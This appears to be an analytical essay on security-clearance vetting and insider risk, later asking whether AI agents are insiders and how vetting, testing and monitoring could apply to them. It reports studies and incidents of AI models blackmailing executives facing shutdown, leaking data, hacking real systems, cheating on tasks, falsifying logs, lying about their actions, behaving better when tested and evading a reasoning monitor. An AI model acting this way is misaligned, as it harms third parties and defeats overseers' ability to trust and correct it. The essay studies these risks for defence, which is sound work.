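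The administration argues that the Constitution gives the president control over access to secrets and that judges may not second-guess how he uses it. Its lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, told a federal appeals court in May 2026 that this holds even if the president acts because of a person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026). The Texas Lawbook reported that Kambli relied on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision in which the same court held that it couldn't review such disputes. He also argued that existing executive orders on clearances don't bind the president, and that the Constitution doesn't protect a firm's decision to hire lawyers whose conduct the president considers improper.

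The challengers argue that the president was punishing lawyers for the clients they represented. Paul Clement, who spoke for the four firms, said the orders bypassed the careful 13-step analysis officials normally carry out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation supporting Zaid, argued that lawyers would become reluctant to take politically sensitive cases.

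The challengers have won every ruling so far. Four district judges struck down the orders against the four firms. In December 2025 another district judge, Amir Ali, temporarily barred the government from applying the March memorandum to Zaid. Ali found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's legal work, in breach of the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. He also found that the government had probably violated due process by damaging Zaid's reputation and career without giving him a chance to respond.

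Ali ruled only on how the government had revoked Zaid's clearance, which he thought *Egan* left open to review, and not on whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the order protects only Zaid and leaves the government free to revoke his clearance for other reasons through normal agency procedures. In January 2026 the government said it would comply during its appeal, but did not rule out trying again to revoke the clearance on new grounds.

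The appeals court heard the Zaid and law-firm cases on the same day in May 2026. Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, suggested that the substance of a revocation was "just not for" the federal courts, according to Law & Crime. The other two judges, both Obama appointees, asked whether a president could deny access to a group because of its racial makeup, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

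The government has a serious argument about presidential power, since presidents created most of the rules on statements of reasons and hearings, and a president can change them. But in *Egan* the Supreme Court deferred to officials who had assessed one man's record, and nobody individually assessed Zaid before the March memorandum. If the government wins outright, the appeal procedures will still bind agencies but will offer little protection to anyone the president names personally. If Zaid wins only on procedure, an agency might reach the same result by following the proper steps, but it would have to give specific reasons that he could answer.

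### Staying too long and waiting too long

The executive branch can also fail to act on problems its own officials have found. In September 2026 the Homeland Security Department's Inspector General reported that dozens of employees at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence and citizenship, had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest the employees had spent years in national-security posts without proper vetting.

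That reply doesn't settle the matter, because someone can fail proper vetting and still keep the post. Bureaucracy Times' *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026) says this happened after some clearance denials, and that the agency's policy didn't specify who had to remove the employee. The site is a small blog, but the problem is plausible. The security office can deny a clearance, while personnel staff and managers control the job, so each may expect another to act. An agency could fix this by naming one official who must move or remove the employee by a set date.

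Other employees wait a long time for any decision. In May 2024 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that FBI clearance suspensions of six months or more had lasted about a year and a half on average. The FBI could leave people unpaid during that time. The department also had no adequate way for someone suspended for more than a year to bring a retaliation complaint.

Marcus Allen, an FBI operations specialist, lost his access in early 2022 after officials questioned his allegiance over material he had circulated about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The FBI restored his clearance in 2024 and agreed to give him 27 months of back pay. Back pay replaces lost wages, but it doesn't help a suspended employee pay the rent during the suspension, and it may come too late to prevent debts that would count against the employee at the next review.

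A long suspension protects secrets even if the person is innocent, so the security office has little reason to hurry. If each decision had a deadline, and the agency had to keep paying the person after missing it, the agency would bear some of the cost of delay. Complicated cases would still need extensions, since a rushed decision can be wrong.

### Deterring harm by supporting staff

Most of these responses start after a concern arises. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT have studied whether employers can prevent some insider acts by treating staff better, an approach they call positive deterrence. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) considers three things that may make staff less likely to harm their employer: engagement with their work, good relations with colleagues, and perceived organisational support, which is how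 far employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing.

The researchers examined a few past insider cases and surveyed organisations that belonged to an information-sharing group on insider threats. The survey asked how each organisation treated its staff and how often insiders had deliberately misused its systems. More supportive organisations tended to report fewer incidents. The researchers concluded that organisational support was the most promising place to start.

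This is weak evidence that support prevents insider acts. The sample was small, and its members had chosen to join the group. The survey also relied on what staff at each organisation knew and were willing to report, rather than asking employees in general how supported they felt. An employer that has just suffered a theft may tighten its controls and become less supportive, so low support could be a result of insider acts rather than a cause. Employers who watch their networks more closely may also find more incidents.

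A study of ordinary theft gives better evidence of cause and effect. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg reported on three factories owned by one company, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. Managers at one explained the cut fully and said they regretted it, while managers at the other gave a short, impersonal explanation. Theft rose at both, but much more where the explanation was poor, and changed little at the factory with no pay cut. Three factories is a small sample, and stealing tools is very different from selling secrets. Support would probably also do little to stop someone who joined in order to spy.

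Still, considerate treatment costs little and has other benefits, so an agency needs less evidence to try it than to suspend people. An agency with many offices could train managers at half of them, chosen at random, to handle grievances and discipline fairly. Serious insider cases would be too rare to compare, but the agency could compare the number of security violations in the two groups and ask staff in both whether they would report a colleague who worried them.

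## Whether an AI system is an insider

Government agencies now give AI agents, as well as employees, authorised access to their networks. These agents are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent might search a database, run code or send an email, using its own account or an employee's. If it does harm with that access, the result may look much like the work of a disloyal or careless employee. Whether it counts as an insider matters because a programme responsible only for people may never examine what an agent does.

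### Risks that involve AI but come from people

Employees can misuse AI. Collins (2026), in *It's 100 percent a national security threat*, reported that an Accenture contractor connected an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and then sent data to a high-risk website. CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). In both cases a person made the risky decision, and existing insider-threat rules already cover that person.

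People who build AI systems can also betray trust. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton that the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting people with access to sensitive AI separately from the danger that AI agents will act against the systems they run on.

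The two dangers can combine. A bribed engineer at an AI company could train a model to leak secrets, and an agency that installed the model would have a harmful agent on its network even if all its own staff were loyal. Vetting the engineer might prevent this, but the agency would usually have to rely on the company to do it.

### The argument from access and harm

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models themselves as a source of insider risk. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the memorandum in June. Under its two-part test, an insider has authorised access to important resources and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

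The evidence for the first part is strong. The Department of Defense has put AI models on classified networks, including those it labels Impact Levels 6 and 7. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use it to create agents authorised to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA reportedly uses AI models to look for weaknesses in computer systems.

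The AI systems in these examples have very different amounts of access. A chatbot that summarises a secret report can read it but may have no way to send it anywhere. An agent that can run code and contact other systems could do far more damage. The number of GenAI.mil users shows how common AI has become in the department, but not how many of its AI systems have the wider access of such an agent.

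Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on laboratory tests for the second part. Models in these tests have leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves to other computers, secretly used forbidden tools and lied about what they had done. These are examples of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. Models also make mistakes, and one that copied a classified paragraph into an unclassified summary would disclose a secret without being misaligned.

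Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so at work, but they still conclude that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That goes too far, because it would require knowing how often agents do harm in government offices, and the memorandum has no such figure. But governments vet clerks before they have done anything wrong, and the evidence is good enough to justify similar caution about agents.

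Martin and Mercer had reached a similar view in 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an article for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They point out that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness, can cause harm by accident, and can be manipulated by criminals or hostile states. Unlike people, most AI systems can't yet do much physical damage directly. Security staff also know even less about the early warning signs in an AI system than about those in a person. Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones, but offer little evidence beyond research showing that some models can already deceive.

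### Rules written for people

Pistillo and colleagues found that most American insider-threat rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel". Their examples are a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act, the Department of Defense's instruction on insider threats, and the security manual for cleared contractors. They call this a coverage gap and suggest it may make AI models a greater risk than staff, for whom insider-threat programmes already exist.

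Martin and Mercer note that their definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". The same change would extend the American rules to AI agents, but the rules still wouldn't be usable. For example, they require awareness training and signed monitoring agreements, which make no sense for software.

Monitoring could also go wrong if an agent works through an employee's account. The logs may show only that the account copied 400 files, and the hub might open an inquiry into the employee, who did not know what the agent was doing.

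According to Security Today, CISA's September 2026 guide covers the use of AI to deceive staff. It also covers insiders who poison a model's training data, alter the model itself, or expose information through unapproved AI tools. Those insiders are all human, and SecureWorld notes that the guide does not cover the risk created by AI systems themselves.

Governments have instead addressed AI agents in cybersecurity guidance. In May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate. CISA and the NSA are among its co-authors.

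Much of the advice concerns permissions. In one example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work.

The agencies also warn about agents that no attacker has compromised. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and an agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down.

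The behaviour that worries Pistillo and colleagues appears in official guidance, but the agencies don't assign it to insider-threat programmes. They use the term "insider threat" for an agent that an attacker has compromised. They regard AI systems as IT and want organisations to manage them under existing cybersecurity frameworks, although they concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

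The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but the Department of Defense already authorises agents to work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

### Blackmail at an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known test of whether AI models would act like malicious insiders. Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair.

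These were the highest blackmail rates among the models Anthropic singled out.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Some models blackmailed much less often. In an adapted version of the scenario, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 per cent of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9 per cent and its o4-mini in 1 per cent. In another scenario, models could leak confidential designs to a competitor whose aims matched their own instructions. Leaking was also common, and models from every developer leaked or blackmailed in at least some runs.

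When the researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's instructions and the company's plans, models almost never did harm. Either one alone could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Direct orders against such behaviour made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

In a version of the experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A low rate in a test may therefore be misleading if the model can recognise tests.

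Anthropic later reported rates near zero for newer Claude models. That is progress on this behaviour, and it makes the 2025 figures a poor guide to the models that agencies install now. But the scenario was famous by then, and developers could have trained models to avoid the behaviour in it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Events in 2026 showed that such tests can miss a lot.

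### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

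METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without doing the tasks. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale.

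The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable, so the exact percentages are less certain than the main events.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four similar but smaller-scale incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

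In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its targets were real, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode.

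Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment. It attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release tests hadn't indicated misalignment this severe.

In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models were in a simulation and stated this before doing harm.

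The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident with Mythos 5. This time the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Whether these agents acted as insiders depends on which access they had been given.

| Incident | Access the agents had | What they did without permission |
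|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | Permission to install software from an internal store | Communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four incidents | An internet connection, left open by mistake | Broke into outside organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | An internet connection, provided deliberately | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

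None of the agents had authorised access to the organisations they broke into. OpenAI's agents were outside attackers to Hugging Face but more like insiders to OpenAI, because they used a permission meant for installing software to send messages that OpenAI had tried to prevent. A later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate, fits the insider pattern better.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI models can take seriously harmful actions outside a staged scenario, which is the second half of the Apollo test. They are weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do with access that an agency had knowingly given it for everyday work.

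### Contrived tests

Anthropic's researchers designed the 2025 experiment to leave the model few options besides accepting defeat or doing harm, and they put the compromising emails where it would find them. Situations this clear-cut are rare in an ordinary office. Critics can reasonably say that the result shows what a model might do in a fictional scenario, and that the rates of harmful behavior don't predict how an agent that processes travel claims would act.

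The 2026 incidents partly answer this objection. The models attacked real companies, and nobody had designed the tests to tempt them into doing so. But the models had instructions to hack something and were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for an agency like the NSA, which reportedly uses AI for cybersecurity work. The objection is still reasonable for routine office work, because there is little evidence from such work. Pistillo and colleagues cite only occasional examples of odd behaviour outside the laboratory.

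### Human motives in software

Words like "betrayal" and "blackmail" suggest a mind with grievances and plans. A model trained on human writing may write like a desperate employee because the scenario reads like a thriller. One of OpenAI's agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but that doesn't show it was excited.

Anthropic made a related mistake in July 2026, when it stated that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September because the claim had rested on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. By then, researchers had edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers can use experiments like this to learn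 what changes a model's behaviour without assuming that its explanations are true.

The objection is a good reason not to look for greed or resentment in an AI agent. It is a weaker argument against calling the agent an insider, because the American definition of insider threat doesn't require a hostile motive. The objection applies more strongly to Martin and Mercer's definition, which depends on betraying trust, because it is unclear whether software can do that.

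### Whether ordinary security is enough

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that long-established cybersecurity practices still determine the outcome of such cases. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. If agents are just software, an agency can restrict their permissions, keep them off networks they don't need and log what they do.

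McKerchar is right about those cases, but isolation works best for an agent being tested. An agent that drafts intelligence reports has to read intelligence, and one that answers email has to be able to send it. Ordinary access controls determine whether an account may open a file, but usually not whether there is a good reason to open it. Governments created insider-threat programmes because people with valid permissions can misuse them, and agents can too.

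Checking an agent's reasons can fail too. Anthropic tested whether a new monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. The CIA made a similar mistake when it accepted Aldrich Ames's story about his wife's rich family without checking. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour in tests.

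Some of the disagreement is about which office should be responsible. If an agency's cybersecurity team already examines how agents use their permitted access and can cut them off quickly, calling the agents insiders adds little. But if that team looks only for outside attackers and the hub looks only at people, nobody checks what the agents do with their access.

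## Applying the vetting procedures to an AI system

Whichever office is responsible for an AI agent has to decide what to check. A hypothetical agent, for example, sorts documents on a Secret network. It reads each incoming report, labels it by subject, ranks its urgency and sends it to the analysts who cover that subject. It runs on an AI model that a private company developed and takes 100,000 actions a day. Governments already know how to vet a clerk for this job, and some of their procedures suit the agent much better than others.

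Two proposals cover much of this topic. Martin and Mercer look for an AI counterpart to each measure that employers take before and after trusting a person. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, argues that intelligence agencies should reinvestigate AI models as they do cleared staff, and reopen any analysis that an unreliable model influenced. Both proposals rely on analogy, and neither tests whether the measures work on AI.

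### Grading the role

Position designation carries over well to AI systems because it rates the job rather than the person. An AI system that sorts Secret reports on a classified network would hold at least a noncritical-sensitive position, as a clerk doing the same work would. The Five Eyes agencies, however, advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would keep the system off that network altogether.

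The estimate of possible harm has to be higher for an AI system, though. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems tend to have access to far more information than people do, because they are used to process it quickly. A clerk might copy a few hundred reports within a day of turning disloyal, while an AI system that sorts reports could mishandle 100,000 in the same time.

Supervision is also a weaker safeguard for the sorter. The 2010 grading manual deducts points if a supervisor reviews the work. At ten seconds per action, checking one day of the sorter's work would take about 278 hours, or a full day's work for 35 people. A supervisor can check only a sample, so a grader should deduct few points for the review.

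The sorter could also do serious harm without disclosing anything, because a report that it ranks last may never reach an analyst. Position designation covers this kind of harm too. Graves compares the danger to Israel's failure to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of the preparations but gave them less weight because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority. A sorter with a similar bias would apply it to every report.

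Graves treats an AI system as a counterintelligence concern when it has trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. The sorter meets that test because it ranks reports, while a program that only filed them by date would not. She doesn't want counterintelligence officers to handle every AI fault, and classes a wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem.

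### Investigating the model

Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on a job applicant transfers directly to AI, but they suggest several analogies. They compare a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. They also compare the training data to an applicant's associates, and the place where the developer built the model to an applicant's nationality.

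Origin matters more for an AI model than the last analogy suggests, because a developer can deliberately train a behaviour into a model, while a birthplace doesn't determine what a person will do. Martin and Mercer add that technology companies often leave fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, to poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. An investigator could therefore ask who was able to alter the model or its training data, and whether anyone had vetted them.

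Credit reports and interviews with neighbours have no equivalent for an AI system, but identity checks do, and they may work better on a model than on a person. No identity check revealed that Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong was letting someone in China do his work, whereas a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can confirm that the installed model is the one the testers examined.

In 2025 Martin and Mercer wrote that an AI system would not have a criminal record, but that an organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. By December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, was running a similar public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It holds reports on 78 models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються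 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the rates for several models that did worse than OpenAI's.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
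| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is much less serious than espionage, but an agency would worry about a clerk who did the same. Models differ enough that choosing the right one could matter more than any later safeguard.

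A model's record also depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An agency choosing a model to sort documents would learn more from tests of document sorting.

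The applicant interview does not carry over well to AI systems. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An investigator should check a model's account against the logs.

### What a clean test record proves

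Testing the model on the work it would do is the best substitute for a background investigation. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke misconduct under the conditions where the agency plans to use the model. Testers can run thousands of these tests because a model doesn't get tired or bored, far more than a human applicant could sit through.

Suppose testers give the sorter 3,000 independent trials, each consisting of one action that could go seriously wrong, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At 100,000 actions a day, the sorter could still fail up to about 100 times a day.

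Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer, so it is easy to work out how much testing a stricter limit would need.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows at 100,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 a day |
| 110 million | 1 in 36.5 million | 1 a year |

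These are upper limits, and the real rate could be zero. But to rule out more than one failure a year, an agency would need to run as many trials as the sorter performs actions in three years. That standard might be reasonable for leaking a source's name but far too strict for mislabelling a report on grain prices, so an agency should set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers may learn little more from 3,000 small variations on 30 documents than from the original 30. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that it runs each variant five times, which would make 125 runs if every scenario had one variant. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a cheating rate of about 2.4 per cent, and five repeats of one scenario aren't fully independent.

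Test conditions may not match real use. If an agent sorts incoming reports, for example, the test reports may be tidier than real ones. In real use, an adversary who learns that an agent reads the reports could plant hidden commands in one. The agent may also keep notes that affect its decisions after weeks of work, which a short test would miss. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

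An agency could reduce these differences by running the sorter alongside its clerks for a month, on real documents, without acting on its decisions. This is the reverse of an interim clearance, which lets a person start work before vetting is finished.

### Adjudicating

An adjudicator would then weigh the evidence against written criteria. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adapting the adjudicative guidelines for AI models but don't go through all thirteen. The ratings in this table are inferred from the purpose of each guideline.

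| SEAD 4 guideline | Counterpart in an AI system | How close |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Training that favours another government's aims | Partial |
| B. Foreign influence | A developer, supplier or data source that a foreign state could control | Partial |
| C. Foreign preference | None, since a model has no citizenship or passport | None |
| D. Sexual behaviour | None | None |
| E. Personal conduct | False accounts of its own actions | Close |
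| F. Financial considerations | None | None |
| G. Alcohol consumption | None | None |
| H. Drug involvement | None | None |
| I. Psychological conditions | Erratic behaviour in tests | Partial |
| J. Criminal conduct | A record of cheating or breaking into systems | Partial |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking or misplacing classified text | Close |
| L. Outside activities | Connections to the developer or to other customers' systems | Partial |
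| M. Use of information technology | Exceeding its permissions | Close |

Five guidelines have no counterpart for an AI system, including the one on finances, which are the most common reason for refusing people access. The three guidelines that match most closely cover honesty, handling secrets and using computers. All three concern conduct that testers can observe, so they avoid much of the doubt about whether debt or a foreign relative makes someone dangerous.

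The guidelines also leave out competence, which a hiring manager normally judges. Martin and Mercer count competence, consistency, integrity and benign intentions as parts of trustworthiness, and think that all but the last translate reasonably well to AI. The sorter needs a competence test because sending a secret report to the wrong office by mistake can do as much harm as sending it there on purpose.

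Some of the whole-person factors still apply, such as how serious the misconduct was and how likely it is to happen again, but age and maturity don't. Rehabilitation means something different for an AI system because a developer can retrain it. The retrained model may have new faults that nobody has tested for.

The rule that "any doubt" counts against the applicant would exclude every model if adjudicators read it literally, because no number of clean trials removes all doubt. Judges don't read it literally when the applicant is a person. For a model, an agency could set the highest failure rate it would accept for the role before it sees the test results, which would make it harder for the agency to lower the standard afterward for a useful product.

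### A model that did not pass

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), a decision that resembles refusing a clearance. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray reports that it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both evaluations. An adjudicator would recognise these problems as concerns under Guidelines M and E.

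OpenAI's decision against the release, like a clearance refusal, rested on the risk of future harm. But OpenAI was judging its own product, while an adjudicator works for the government and gains nothing from approving an applicant. The decision is more credible because OpenAI presumably expected to profit from the release. An agency can't assume that every developer would make the same choice, so it needs its own tests and standard.

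A developer can keep testing a rejected model in isolation. If models that fail the evaluations also behave worse on realistic work than models that pass, that would be evidence that the evaluations are useful. Human vetting has never had a comparable test, because an agency can't follow up the people it refuses.

In November Gray Swan tested a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent. This low rate is a good sign, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, because Gray Swan used different tests.

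### Rechecking when something changes

Graves would have agencies keep rechecking a model after they buy it, rather than approve it once and trust it indefinitely. The rechecks would account for current threats, changes in how the developer trains the model, failures AI companies have newly discovered, and the work the model now does. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want agencies to keep validating a model's reliability while it is in use.

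Checks on an AI system should be timed differently from checks on people. People change gradually and often out of sight, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same until someone changes them. But Martin and Mercer describe several ways a sound system can become untrustworthy after an organisation installs it. New training data may change its aims during an upgrade, well-meaning developers may alter its instructions little by little, and an attacker may insert commands into what it reads.

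The recheck triggers below are an inference from these risks and from the way agents work. They are not an official list.

| Trigger | Reason to recheck |
|---|---|
| New weights | The model is in effect a new applicant, and its earlier clean trials no longer count |
| New instructions | The same model may behave differently when told to work faster or to use its own judgement |
| New tools or permissions | It can now do harm that earlier tests didn't cover |
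| New sources of data | The documents may differ from those in the tests, or contain planted commands |
| New agents working alongside it | Agents can copy one another's rule-breaking |
| A failure in another organisation | Other copies of the model probably have the same fault |
| An unexplained change in its behaviour | Someone may have tampered with it |

Vetting each new version of the model could be expensive. If the developer releases one every two months and the agency wants 300,000 clean trials, the agency has to run all 300,000 again for each version. It might sensibly skip some upgrades. It would also need a contract that forbids the developer from changing the model without notice.

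Retesting at fixed intervals still has some use, because attackers find new methods even if the model stays the same. The agency could also repeat its tests every few months, which would cost far less than sending investigators to interview a clerk's neighbours again.

### Monitoring the agent

The 2012 standards already require agencies to monitor classified networks, and the same logging can cover the AI sorter. The sorter needs its own account so that analysts can distinguish its actions from an employee's. Warning signs such as debt and divorce don't apply to it, so the remaining signs are in how it handles information and systems.

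Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who would work for the agency rather than the company that sold the model. This officer would have a clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to understand what model auditors produce. Each day the officer would check which data the AI agents had opened, which intelligence products they had helped shape, and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations, as they do with people.

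The officer would have a kind of evidence that the FBI never had about Robert Hanssen, because researchers can partly inspect what happens inside a model. Graves describes a method from Anthropic, Natural Language Autoencoders, that translates some of a model's internal number patterns into ordinary language. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection.

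The translation is incomplete, and Graves adds that it doesn't read a model's mind. An agency would also need the weights or the developer's help to use it. Still, she argues that an agency that can inspect a trusted system and chooses not to will find that choice hard to defend later. She is right about roles like the sorter's, where an error could affect thousands of reports before anyone noticed a pattern.

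The base rate works differently for AI systems because copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose an agency employs 500 clerks, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is 39 per cent, but there will rarely be more than one or two. Now suppose the agency runs 500 copies of one model, and the model's weights have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that no copy has the fault and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 500 have it. The average number of harmful members is 0.5 in both cases, but the risk is very different.

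Bayes' formula still applies, but the agency has to estimate the probability that the model has the fault, rather than the share of copies that have it. A confirmed failure in one copy is evidence against all of them, so investigators should check how the others handled similar documents.

Shared faults are also harder to detect. Monitoring software often looks for a user who behaves differently from colleagues in the same job. If all 500 copies play down reports about the same country, none will stand out, so the agency would have to compare them with clerks or a different model. A shared fault might still appear in only a few copies on a given day, because they read different documents and their responses vary somewhat by chance.

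### Limiting what it can do

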